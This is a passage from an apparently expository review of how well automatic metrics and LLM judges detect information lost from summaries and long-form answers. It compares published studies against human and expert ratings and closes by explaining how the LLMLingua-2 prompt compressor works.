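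Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, reversed truncation by starting from an empty text and adding a scientific summary back one sentence at a time. They did this for 50 documents from each of four collections. Average ROUGE-L had a correlation of −0.63 with the number of sentences added, although it should have risen with each sentence. BERTScore never moved in the expected direction.

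The fall in average ROUGE-L may reflect how the scores were averaged more than how the metric behaves. If the complete summary was also the reference, each added sentence must raise a document's ROUGE-L, because precision stays perfect and recall can only grow. The average could then fall only through a change in the mix of documents, since only long summaries are still growing at the later steps.

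### Rewrites that leave the facts alone

A factual-consistency metric scores how well the source supports the statements in a summary, without using a reference summary. It is designed to detect distortions and inventions, so omissions do not lower the score.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested several of these metrics on mostly short documents. They compared how much scores changed after human corrections to faulty summaries and after harmless rewordings by GPT-4. Some scores changed more after the rewordings. Adding an unrelated but true sentence from the source often raised a faulty summary's score as much as correcting it did.

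Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, extended this to long sources. They used 260 summaries of science fiction stories, 351 summaries of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 long answers to questions about computer science research. The sources averaged between about 6,100 and 14,700 tokens, more than most of the metrics can process at once. So for each summary sentence $s$, a program found the most similar sentences in the source and added $w$ neighbouring sentences on each side of them. The metric $M$ then scored the sentence against each resulting snippet $d_k$ and kept the best result:

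$$\text{score}(s) = \max_{k} M\big(s, d_k^{(w)}\big)$$

The average over all sentences is the summary's score.

GPT-4o rewrote every summary in seven ways, with instructions not to omit anything or alter the meaning. The table shows average scores on the court judgments for five of the rewrites.

| Metric | Original | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Simpler sentences | More concise | True sentence added |
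|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore by 0.14 and SummaC-Conv by 0.12, while UniEval and MiniCheck stayed fairly steady. Scores shifted most on legal text. On the computer science answers, no rewording changed any metric's average by more than 0.04, perhaps because those answers draw on several papers that repeat the same evidence.

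The largest drops came from a rewrite that was supposed to introduce logically equivalent negations. MiniCheck fell from 0.84 to 0.40 on the judgments and UniEval from 0.82 to 0.39. Many of these rewrites were false, though Mujahid and colleagues read the drops as a weakness in the metrics. One original says that a type of neural network learns from observations of fluid dynamics, and the rewrite says that it does not. An automatic check flagged between 54% and 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original, compared with about 5% at most for any other rewrite. A metric should give lower scores to sentences that contradict the original. Ramprasad and Wallace provide some cleaner evidence of a weakness from short texts, where MiniCheck and UniEval often marked down negations that did keep the meaning.

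The automatic check looked for contradictions, so it could not detect omissions, and the "more concise" rewrites seem to contain many unintended ones. In a published example, GPT-4o cut a story summary from 17 sentences to five, dropping the rotten grass mats that the imprisoned women sit on and the two torches that light their cell. Across all the story summaries, this type of rewrite lowered the average scores of the two steadiest metrics only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.53 for MiniCheck and from 0.68 to 0.67 for UniEval.

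### How much evidence the metric receives

The amount of source text around each retrieved sentence had a larger effect than any rewording. On the original court summaries, AlignScore averaged 0.36 with single source sentences, 0.52 with one neighbour on each side and 0.64 with two. MiniCheck rose from 0.47 to 0.60. The two SummaC metrics changed by at most 0.03. For the story summaries, MiniCheck averaged between 0.11 and 0.19 on retrieved snippets but 0.56 in the rewriting tests, where it received the whole story.

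Humans wrote these summaries, so the higher scores are plausibly closer to the truth. But Mujahid and colleagues had no human judgments of accuracy to compare the scores with, and did not check whether false summaries would also score higher with more context.

The same gap affects their result on information-dense claims. They measured a claim's density as its average similarity to every sentence in the source, so a broad statement that compresses many passages has a higher density than a specific one with its evidence in one place. On the court judgments, scores fell steadily as density rose, most sharply for AlignScore and BARTScore. The stories showed a weaker version of this pattern, but for the computer science answers, broad claims tended to score higher. Mujahid and colleagues conclude that the metrics are less reliable when evidence is scattered. This is reasonable, since each claim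 is compared with only a few snippets at a time, but lower scores could also mean that broad claims are more often slightly wrong.

### Why a small difference is hard to read

BERTScore can stay the same when a summary loses facts, so two summarisers may tie even if one leaves off the end of every summary. Scores from factual-consistency metrics can change when only the wording does, so a summariser that beats another by 0.10 on AlignScore may be more accurate, or may just phrase things more like the source. On the court judgments, paraphrasing produced a gap larger than 0.10 with no change in the facts.

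BERTScore can respond more to changes in wording than to lost facts. When Cachola and colleagues had a language model lengthen or shorten summaries without changing their content, BERTScore moved by at least 5% each time. Removing one fact in ten from a near-copy lowers it by about 1%. These figures come from different texts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ordinary variation in wording can change the score several times more than the information loss a developer is trying to detect. Averaging over many summaries doesn't remove the problem if one system consistently writes in a different style.

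### Planted errors and natural ones

Planted errors are more clear-cut than the errors that models make by themselves. Truncation leaves a broken sentence at the end, which a language model's own omissions do not, so a metric might pass the test by reacting to the bad grammar rather than the missing fact. Researchers who plant omissions to test LLM judges face the same problem.

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) found that planted errors had a clearly different distribution from the real errors of summarisation models. In one family of models trained on XSum, a set of news articles with very short summaries, 60% of the errors were invented content. Error detectors trained on planted errors did poorly on real ones.

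For this reason a failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. A metric that misses a crude cut is unlikely to catch a subtle omission, but one that catches the cut may still miss subtler losses. Failed tests are also limited as evidence, since the truncation result may be partly due to news summaries putting the main event first. He and colleagues add that BLEU passed all their translation tests, yet it agrees less well with human ratings than metrics that failed some of them.

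## Comparisons of metric scores with human ratings

To test whether a metric agrees with readers, researchers compare its scores with human ratings of answers that models write. These answers differ in length, wording, accuracy and completeness all at once, whereas tests with planted errors measure only how a score responds to a known loss.

Xian and colleagues compared metric scores with human ratings for long-form question answering. They gave seven language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5, questions from three datasets. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions whose right answer depends on how one reads them, ANTIQUE contains open-ended questions that people posted on Yahoo! Answers, and WikiEval contains factual questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. People rated 2,079 of the 5,236 usable answers (343 from ASQA, 1,386 from ANTIQUE and 350 from WikiEval), with a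 reference answer shown beside each one. They judged correctness, meaning freedom from factual errors, and informativeness, meaning enough relevant detail without omissions or padding.

The table shows Spearman correlations between these ratings and four automatic scores. The LLM judge is GPT-4o, once with coarse instructions and once with fine-grained ones. For each dataset, the first column gives the figure Xian and colleagues label "average", and the second gives the plain mean of their figures for the seven models.

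| Metric | ASQA, "average" | ASQA, mean | ANTIQUE, "average" | ANTIQUE, mean | WikiEval, "average" | WikiEval, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.24 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Judge, coarse | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Judge, fine-grained | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

If the "average" were an average, the two columns would match, but on ANTIQUE they are far apart. BERTScore's correlations for the seven models there range from −0.10 to 0.26, so no weighted average of them could be −0.24. The fine-grained judge's 0.85 is higher than its correlation for any single model. Xian and colleagues do not explain the row, but they describe calculating correlations "across the entire dataset". The most likely explanation is that they pooled all seven models' answers and calculated one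 coefficient.

A pooled coefficient also reflects differences between models. If the −0.24 was computed that way, the models whose answers people liked better tended to get lower BERTScores on ANTIQUE. Within a single model's answers, BERTScore had almost no relation to the ratings. Either way, BERTScore is no use on these questions, but it looks misleading from the pooled figure and like noise from the mean.

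The correlations for single models are also imprecise. On ASQA and WikiEval, each is based on only about 50 answers, so chance alone moves it by about 0.14 in either direction. The spread in BERTScore's correlations on ASQA, from 0.03 for GPT-3.5 to 0.34 for Mistral, may therefore be mostly due to chance.

### Why closed factual questions come out better

ROUGE-L and BERTScore do well on WikiEval and badly on ANTIQUE, which Xian and colleagues attribute to the kinds of questions in each dataset. WikiEval's questions have definite answers, so a correct answer has to contain much the same names and dates as the reference, and low similarity usually means that something is missing or wrong. ANTIQUE's questions can have several good answers that share little beyond the topic. If someone asks how to stop a dog barking at night, for example, the reference may recommend more exercise while a good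 answer recommends moving the dog's bed.

That can't be the whole reason, because ASQA is factual too and BERTScore's correlation there is only 0.16. ASQA questions need a paragraph that covers several short answers, one for each reading of the question. Exact match on the short answers had a correlation of 0.41, about the same as the judge with coarse instructions. BERTScore scores the whole paragraph, and its low correlation looks like the dilution the formula predicts, here in answers that were not deliberately damaged.

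The LLM judges did much better than the similarity metrics on ASQA and ANTIQUE but not on WikiEval, where both versions scored slightly below BERTScore. Xian and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of informativeness and correctness separately on ANTIQUE. The judges' scores matched the informativeness ratings somewhat more closely, especially for questions that ask for a comparison or for personal experience. LLM judges may detect uninformative answers more easily than false ones.

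### Length and wording

Xian and colleagues split the answers into five equal groups by length and compared each metric's scores across the groups. ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers got longer. The formulas make this likely, since every token beyond what the reference covers lowers precision. The result also fits the truncation test, in which cutting the end off a news summary raised BERTScore's precision.

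The judges tended to err the other way. On ANTIQUE their scores rose with length more steeply than the human ratings did. On the other two datasets Claude 3.5 gave longer answers higher scores, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 became less likely to give very low ones. (The paper's introduction says that LLM judges have no significant length bias, but its results and conclusion say that they favour longer answers.)

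Favouring either short or long answers makes a metric worse at detecting information loss. BERTScore partly rewards short answers, even when they are short because they omit facts. A judge that scores longer answers higher will mark down many incomplete answers, but it may also score a padded answer that omits three facts above a concise one that includes them all.

Xian and colleagues also measured how rare the words in each answer were, using average inverse document frequency. On ANTIQUE and WikiEval, human ratings had no clear link to word rarity, whereas ROUGE-L and BERTScore depended strongly on it. GPT-4o with fine-grained instructions tended to favour answers with rarer words. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each gave their own answers a higher win rate than the other judges did.

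### Ranking systems and judging single answers

A metric can match human ratings well at the system level, on averages, and badly at the answer level, on each answer separately.

In *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) calculated correlations at both levels. Native speakers wrote questions about facts that are well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine, such as which metro line in Prague is the oldest. Five language models answered the written questions in the local language and in English, which makes six sets of results, and two people judged whether each answer was correct. Reference answers average about 20 to 35 characters, so this is not long-form question answering. It should be an easy case for the metrics, because a short answer that lacks the required fact contains little else that could raise its score.

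| Metric | System-level | Answer-level |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.88 | not reported |
| chrF | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.86 | not reported |
| BLEURT | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Judge, M-Prometheus | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Judge, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The comparisons use Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. ChrF counts short runs of characters that two texts share, and BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. ROUGE-L ranks systems almost as well as the judges do, but for single answers its correlation drops to about half. Libovický and colleagues attribute the good results of the simple overlap metrics to the many names in the answers. These metrics suit names because a name is correct only if its letters match.

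BERTScore has the lowest system-level figure in the table, probably because it gives credit for similar names. "Brno" is a poor substitute for "Ostrava", but both are Czech cities, so their embeddings are likely to be close. The gap on written questions is small, though. When Libovický and colleagues used ranks instead, BERTScore fell behind ROUGE-L only because it put two neighbouring systems in the wrong order in one of the six sets. The published metric scores for the Ukrainian questions repeat the Czech ones, apparently by mistake, but BERTScore also trails ROUGE-L and chrF by rank when Ukraine is left out. BERTScore did far worse on a second group of questions, about photographs, with a system-level correlation of −0.11 compared with 0.84 for ROUGE-L.

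A made-up example shows how a metric can be good at one level and useless at the other. Three systems each answer three questions, and a complete answer to each question would contain ten facts.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, facts present | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| System A, metric | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| System B, facts present | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
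| System B, metric | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| System C, facts present | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| System C, metric | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The metric's average scores rank the systems perfectly (a correlation of 1), but within each system its scores rank the answers exactly backwards (−1). Pooling all nine answers gives a Spearman correlation of 0.64, far from the figure for any single system, so the odd "average" row for ANTIQUE need not be an arithmetic error. Someone could rely on this metric to choose between A and C, but if they used it to find the answers from one system that had lost the most facts, they would select the ones that had lost the fewest.

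Metrics also rank systems more reliably when the systems are further apart in quality. On the Czech questions in *CUS-QA*, the best model got 58.7% right and the worst 23.0%, a gap that even a crude metric can detect. Xian and colleagues repeated GPT-4o's judgements at different temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. On ASQA, where average scores ran from 3.03 to 8.66, none of the ten systems changed rank. On WikiEval, where scores ran only from 6.60 to 8.62, GPT-4o's own answers moved from fourth place to sixth at one temperature and to second at two others.

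### Raters who looked for completeness

Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *LFQA-E*, asked raters to judge something closer to information loss. They assembled 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs of answers, in English from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and in Chinese from exam papers. They deliberately chose close pairs, such as two students' answers with similar marks. For each pair, the raters identified the key information in a reference answer and checked which of the two answers contained more of it. They then chose the more informative and complete answer or declared a tie.

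Each metric had to make the same choice between the first answer, the second and a tie. The table shows how often each metric matched the raters, averaged over the two languages. For the last column, Fan and colleagues left out the pairs that the raters called ties.

| Method | Accuracy, all pairs (%) | Accuracy, ties removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three other people, with doctorates | 79.9 | not reported |
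| Length alone | 47.7 | 49.8 |
| ROUGE-1 | 52.6 | 55.7 |
| BERTScore | 53.3 | 56.3 |
| Reward models (4) | 52.2–59.5 | 55.4–62.8 |
| General LLM judges (5) | 45.2–60.1 | 50.1–64.8 |
| Reasoning models as judges (2) | 58.7–60.9 | 62.4–65.8 |
| Models trained as evaluators (3) | 55.1–59.4 | 58.5–63.7 |

Reward models are networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. With ties removed, BERTScore agreed with human raters on 56.3% of pairs, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. LLM judges agreed with the raters more often, but still not reliably. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, matched the raters on 62.5% of all pairs, though later models may do better. Ties account for part of the disagreement. GPT-4o was the best at recognising them, but it identified only 9.2% in English and 14.6% in Chinese.

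Fan and colleagues attribute the failure of ROUGE and BERTScore to topic matching and dilution. The LLM judges' most common errors were failing to identify the key points and failing to penalise irrelevant or false statements. When comparing two answers about how police track down a fugitive, for example, GPT-4o chose the wrong one because it gave too much weight to unimportant points.

On the Chinese questions, every metric was also less accurate when both answers came from language models, which is the comparison developers most often need. The largest drop was 14.2 percentage points, for the judge DeepSeek-V3.

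Two features of the data complicate these figures. Before the comparison, GPT-4o rewrote the human answers, with instructions to make them more verbose without adding information. Only one of 100 checked rewrites contained a new point, but the published example expands "Serious soil erosion" into a statement that erosion has severely depleted the land. The English references are also weaker than the Chinese ones. They are top-ranked forum answers, and the written guidelines for accepting them required a reasonable, meaningful explanation but not a complete one. An answer could therefore match every point in such a reference and still omit something important.

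### What a blended rating leaves out

Under Xian and colleagues' definition, an answer is less informative if it omits details or repeats itself. Two answers can get the same low rating, one for missing half the facts and the other for stating all of them twice. A metric that detected only repetition would still partly agree with the ratings.

Combining qualities can hide a complete blindness to omissions. Suppose a rating is the sum of completeness $c$ and correctness $k$, which vary equally and independently of each other. A metric that follows correctness perfectly and ignores completeness then has a correlation with the rating of

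$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(k)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(k)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(c)+\mathrm{Var}(k)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

This is higher than the figure for BERTScore on any of Xian and colleagues' three datasets. In real answers the two qualities are probably not independent, because weak models tend to be bad at both. That would raise the correlation further, even if the metric detected no missing facts.

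A low correlation is just as hard to interpret. The metric may miss lost information, the raters may have cared more about something else, or they may have disagreed with one another, which limits the correlation any metric can reach.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human preferences between pairs of long answers, and also reports that existing metrics often fail to reflect human judgement. Each preference records only which answer someone liked better, so collecting more of them does not separate the qualities behind the choice. To get at the reasons, the paper proposes nine rubrics for answer quality. Simple linear models built on those rubrics did about as well as leading LLM evaluators.

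A direct test would count the facts missing from each answer and correlate the metric's scores with that count. The raters in *LFQA-E* did most of this by checking each answer against the reference's key information, but the accuracy figures use only their final choice between the two answers.

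## Studies of how often expert readers agree

How well a metric matches human ratings depends partly on how consistent the raters are. Suppose two experts choose between the same pairs of answers and agree on 55% of them. A program that copied the first expert exactly would match the second 55% of the time, however good the first expert's judgement. If a metric matches the second expert 52% of the time, that could be close to the best result anyone can expect, or the metric may detect very little.

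### How far disagreement limits a metric

Many researchers treat agreement between raters as an upper bound for a metric. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for reports by AI research systems in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. At least three experts, from a pool of 16, compared each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and the majority preference became the pair's label. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues' scoring program matched 65.7% of the labels in a test set, which they say closes most of the gap to the human upper bound.

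How firm that ceiling is depends on why the experts disagreed. Suppose every expert makes the same choice on 43% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Two experts choosing at random match half the time, so they would agree on about 43% + 28.5% of all pairs, or 71.4% using unrounded figures. No metric can predict a random choice better than chance, so the best one would also match an expert on 71.4% of pairs.

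Now suppose that every pair has a better report, and that each expert independently picks it 82.7% of the time. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for $0.827^2 + 0.173^2$, or 71.4%, of pairs. But a metric that always picked the better report would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time. The program's 65.7% is close to the limit in the earlier case but far below it in this one. Both cases produce the same share of unanimous votes, so the overall agreement figures can't show which is nearer the truth.

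For ratings on a scale, there is a formula for the limit. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, applies it to 1,600 summaries of news articles. If $R_1$ is the correlation between two single raters, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters and the highest correlation a metric can reach with that average are

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}, \qquad r_{\max} = \sqrt{R_k}$$

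When experts rated the summaries for relevance, the reliability of a single expert's ratings ($R_1$) was 0.453. Even a perfect metric could therefore reach a correlation of only 0.67 with one expert, or 0.845 with the average of three. Narayanan's LLM judge reached 0.59 with the average of three, about 70% of the maximum. These limits assume that raters share a view of quality and that each adds random error to it.

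*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates the limit from the average correlation between one person's ratings and the combined ratings of the group. It notes that a model can exceed this estimate.

### Five experts and six report-writing systems

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues tested how well a benchmark called ScholarQA-CS2 matches expert opinion. The benchmark consists of computer science questions from real users, and an LLM judge gives each report four scores:

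- Answer recall is the share of necessary points that the report covers. A language model compiles the list of points for each question by pooling material from the systems' reports.
- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

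The overall score is the average of the four.

The team hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. For each of 200 questions, two experts read the same reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, with ties allowed. This gave three pairwise comparisons per question, or 600 in total.

The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs. If they had picked at random among the three possible verdicts (the first report is better, the second is better, or they tie), they would have agreed a third of the time. On that assumption, kappa would be roughly 0.3.

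Much of the disagreement involved ties. Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other had a preference. They report that agreement rises from 55.0% to 82.9% if such cases earn half credit, but this can't be right, since half credit for every disagreement would only raise it to 77.5%. Full credit would explain the figure. In that case, the experts had opposite preferences on about 17% of the pairs, and only one of them had a preference on another 28%.

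The benchmark score matched the experts' preferences on 51.6% of the pairs, nearly as often as the experts matched each other. That doesn't make it nearly as good as an expert, because when both experts gave the same verdict, the score matched it only 62.4% of the time. Expert inconsistency therefore explains only part of the mismatch. Some of the rest came from one system, Elicit, which the benchmark ranked second and the experts fifth. Hwang and colleagues suspect that putting all reports into one format hurt Elicit's reports.

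Agreement also depended on which systems the experts were comparing. They agreed on 73.1% of the pairs from the systems they ranked first and last, but on only 55.3% of the pairs from the two best systems. The benchmark score matched the experts on 83.7% of the pairs from the first and last systems, so here it did exceed the experts' agreement with each other. This is easy when one system is clearly better, because a metric that always scored that system higher would be right most of the time.

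### Asking about completeness instead of preference

In two smaller experiments, the experts ranked the reports and rated each one on the four qualities the benchmark scores. For recall, they said on a five-point scale whether the report covered everything they had expected. In the near-expert experiment, four experts each chose five benchmark questions in or near their field (60 pairs of reports). In the deep-expert experiment, all five each wrote five questions on topics they knew in depth (75 pairs). The table shows how often each benchmark score matched the experts' overall preference and how often it matched their ratings of the same quality.

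| Benchmark score | Near-experts, preference (%) | Near-experts, same quality (%) | Deep experts, preference (%) | Deep experts, same quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0 | 58.3 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Answer relevance | 31.7 | 43.3 | 22.7 | 54.7 |
| Citation precision | 53.3 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Citation recall | 43.3 | 63.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Average of the four | 65.0 | 66.7 | 57.3 | 58.7 |

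The recall score looks useless when judged by overall preference, but it is one of the better scores when judged by the experts' opinions of the reports' completeness. Its 25% agreement with preferences may be unusually low, since it matched them on 47.3% of the pairs in the main experiment. Even so, a researcher who validated a measure of missing facts only against preferences could easily discard one that works.

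The overall score matched the near-experts better than the deep experts, with Kendall's coefficient for individual reports falling from 0.50 to 0.25. For recall, the coefficient between the benchmark's scores and the experts' ratings fell from 0.49 to 0.21, although the percentage barely changed. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge can stand in for a researcher with general knowledge of a field but not yet for a specialist. The two experiments also differed in their questions, the number of experts and one of the systems, so expertise may not fully explain the gap.

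A plausible reason specialists would differ from the benchmark on completeness is that its list of necessary points may come from the systems' own reports. Such a list can't include a finding that every report omits, but a specialist who wrote the question could still notice the omission.

Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 passages where the LLM judge had disagreed with them about relevance. Near-experts and deep experts kept their own answer about equally often, in 15–17% of cases. In the remaining cases, near-experts were more likely to adopt the judge's answer, while deep experts tended to call the difference subjective.

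The experts also weighted the four qualities differently. One expert's rankings followed their own ratings of relevance and recall most closely. Another gave much more weight to citation recall and relevance. An omitted finding would therefore probably lower a report's ranking more with the first expert than with the second, even if both noticed it.

### Completeness against conciseness

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, found that experts weigh qualities differently. They hired 13 experts in seven fields to compare pairs of answers to 140 questions, mostly from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Each pair contained either two human answers or one human answer and one by GPT-3. The experts chose the better answer and explained why in a paragraph, which took them 15 to 30 minutes per question.

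Four fields had more than one expert. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.65 in history, 0.52 in biology, 0.50 in physics and 0.40 in economics, each based on only 20 questions. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) built a similar dataset, HaluQuestQA, with GPT-4 answers. They found an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36 across seven fields, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law, with only about 15 questions per field. The physics results differ so much between the two studies that they are weak evidence of how much physicists agree, but experts in both studies often preferred different answers.

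The experts' written explanations show some of the reasons they disagree. For a question about how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once, one physicist rejected an answer that compared sound to ocean waves because the two kinds of wave move differently. Another chose that answer because the comparison made the explanation easier to picture.

Xu and colleagues analysed 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 that crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) gave in an earlier study. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and six of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers more often preferred an answer for being concise or specific. The two groups judged different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

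Completeness and conciseness often conflict, since each added fact makes an answer longer. Suppose answer A about the Harrow Lane bridge states all five facts but is wordy, and answer B is short and states three. Two experts both give A 1.0 for completeness and 0.4 for conciseness, and give B 0.6 and 0.9. If the first expert gives completeness 70% of the weight and the second gives it 40%, the first will prefer A and the second will prefer B.

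| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Second expert | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.735 |

The experts agree completely about what B leaves out but prefer different answers, so A and B look equally good on average. Comparing a metric with that average would not reward it for detecting B's two omissions. Xu and colleagues concluded that an overall score for a long answer is not meaningful and recommended rating qualities such as completeness, factuality and ease of understanding separately.

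### Consistent raters can measure the wrong thing

High agreement doesn't guarantee that raters are judging the right quality. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary that Narayanan used. The same LLM judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were not guessing, because each one's ratings had a correlation above 0.6 with the average of the other four. By the formula above, the limits for coherence ratings were similar, at 0.89 for the experts and 0.91 for the crowdworkers.

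The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. The experts' average rating predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the LLM judge did. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause, and the procedures also differed, since the experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores in the second, whereas the crowdworkers rated once. Narayanan says that a correlation with "human ratings" means little unless readers know who the raters were, but doesn't claim that the experts were right.

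### Do experts agree on whether a fact is missing?

If raters disagree mostly because they weigh qualities differently, they should agree more on narrow questions about content. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It analysed 1,163 short descriptions of program code, each scored by three raters, and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 for whether the content was adequate and 0.52 for conciseness. However, all three raters gave identical scores more often for conciseness. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, and the conciseness scores were probably bunched together, which would lower alpha even if raters often agreed.

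In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed comments from peer reviews of research papers. Their agreement was "almost perfect" on whether a comment was correct and had enough evidence, but only moderate on how significant it was. The ratings were heavily skewed towards some answers, which makes high agreement easier to reach, and Cohen's kappa was much lower than the measure used to call the agreement "almost perfect".

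Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, came closest to testing whether experts agree about omissions. They evaluated their company's scientific-paper search tool on biomedical questions, each with two to four claims that a good answer must state. Three experts labelled each claim as stated, contradicted or not addressed, but did not have to decide which answer was better or which facts mattered.

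The expert readers' agreement on whether an answer stated a claim had an alpha of only 0.53, well below the 0.80 that Dorm and Vesterbacka had set in advance as the standard for their LLM judge. Alpha was 0.75 for questions on sepsis and 0.20 for immunology, though the latter figure comes from just 16 claims. Most of the disagreement was about whether the answer stated a claim or didn't address it.

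The wording of the claims may explain some of the disagreement between experts. One required claim is that stroke risk rises in a graded way as a patient's frailty increases. If an answer says only that frail patients have more strokes, one expert might accept it and another might decide that the graded relationship is missing. Raters have to choose yes or no even when a fact is only partly lost.

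The LLM judge agreed with individual experts (average kappa 0.59) more than the experts agreed with each other (0.48). Dorm and Vesterbacka warn that this doesn't show the judge is better than the experts. He, Shan and colleagues showed that such an advantage can arise from how items are selected. They selected the code descriptions on which raters disagreed and put another human rater in the judge's place. That person also seemed to outperform the panel when assessing content, because selecting for disagreement lowers the panel's agreement but not the outsider's.

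### Random error or different needs

Experts may disagree because they share a standard but apply it imperfectly, in which case clearer instructions and more raters should help. When Hwang and colleagues told researchers exactly which claims to check, the researchers matched the LLM judge on 69% of the verdicts about whether citations fully supported a claim, up from 53–63% when they chose the claims themselves. Agreement among the experts who rated Narayanan's news summaries rose from an alpha of 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. They may have corrected their mistakes or given in to their colleagues.

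Experts may instead disagree because they want different things from a text, as their written explanations suggest. Agreement in Lv and colleagues' data was highest for reports on law (kappa 0.50) and lowest for the arts (0.35), where taste presumably matters more. If so, adding raters would give a more precise average of their preferences but wouldn't remove the disagreement. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends comparing automatic evaluators with a range of human perspectives on several criteria, instead of with a single set of reference labels.

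How to measure information loss depends on why expert readers disagree. If disagreement is random error, researchers can average ratings from more readers, calculate how closely a metric could match them, and attribute any remaining gap to the metric. If readers have different needs, the same omission can be a serious loss to one and a welcome cut to another, so no single score will suit both.

Both readings are probably right, but about different questions. There is one right answer to whether the summary of the bridge notice mentions Mill Road, and careful raters with clear rules for partial statements should mostly find it. But whether the omission matters depends on the reader, since a bus passenger needs the route and the council's accountant doesn't. This is another reason to test metrics against a count of missing facts and to ask about importance separately.

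The Pyramid Method's weights combine different writers' views of what is important, but minority views count for less. If only one writer in five mentions the bus route, the route gets the lowest weight, even though passengers need to know it.

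## Published results on prompt compression

Most of the studies so far concern information lost from the output, but prompt compression loses information from the input, as when a program deleted the sentence about buses from the bridge notice. Developers shorten prompts (everything a model receives) because companies charge for each input token and long prompts take longer to process. In *Cmprsr*, Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025) estimate that keeping 30% of a prompt would cut the input bill for GPT-5 by 64%, after including the cost of the smaller model that shortens it.

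Some compressors are given the question in advance and can keep the sentences relevant to it. Most of the studies below test compressors that work without the question, which lets one shortened document be used for any later question. These compressors have to predict which facts people will ask about.

### How LLMLingua-2 chooses which words to drop

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMLingua-2*, built their compressor in three steps:

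1. They split transcripts of council meetings into chunks of at most 512 tokens. They told GPT-4 to make each chunk as short as possible by deleting unimportant words, without changing or reordering the rest.
2. A program compared the shortened chunks with the originals and labelled each original word "preserve" or "discard".
3. They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, to predict these labels from the words on both sides.

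For a new text, the trained network estimates the probability that each word is worth keeping. If the text has $N$ words and the user sets a retention rate of $\tau$, LLMLingua-2 keeps the $\tau N$ words with the highest probabilities, in their original order. Papers often report the compression ratio, $1/\tau$, so a text cut to a third of its length has a ratio of 3. The earlier LLMLingua, which had no such training, drops words that a small language model can easily predict from the preceding text.

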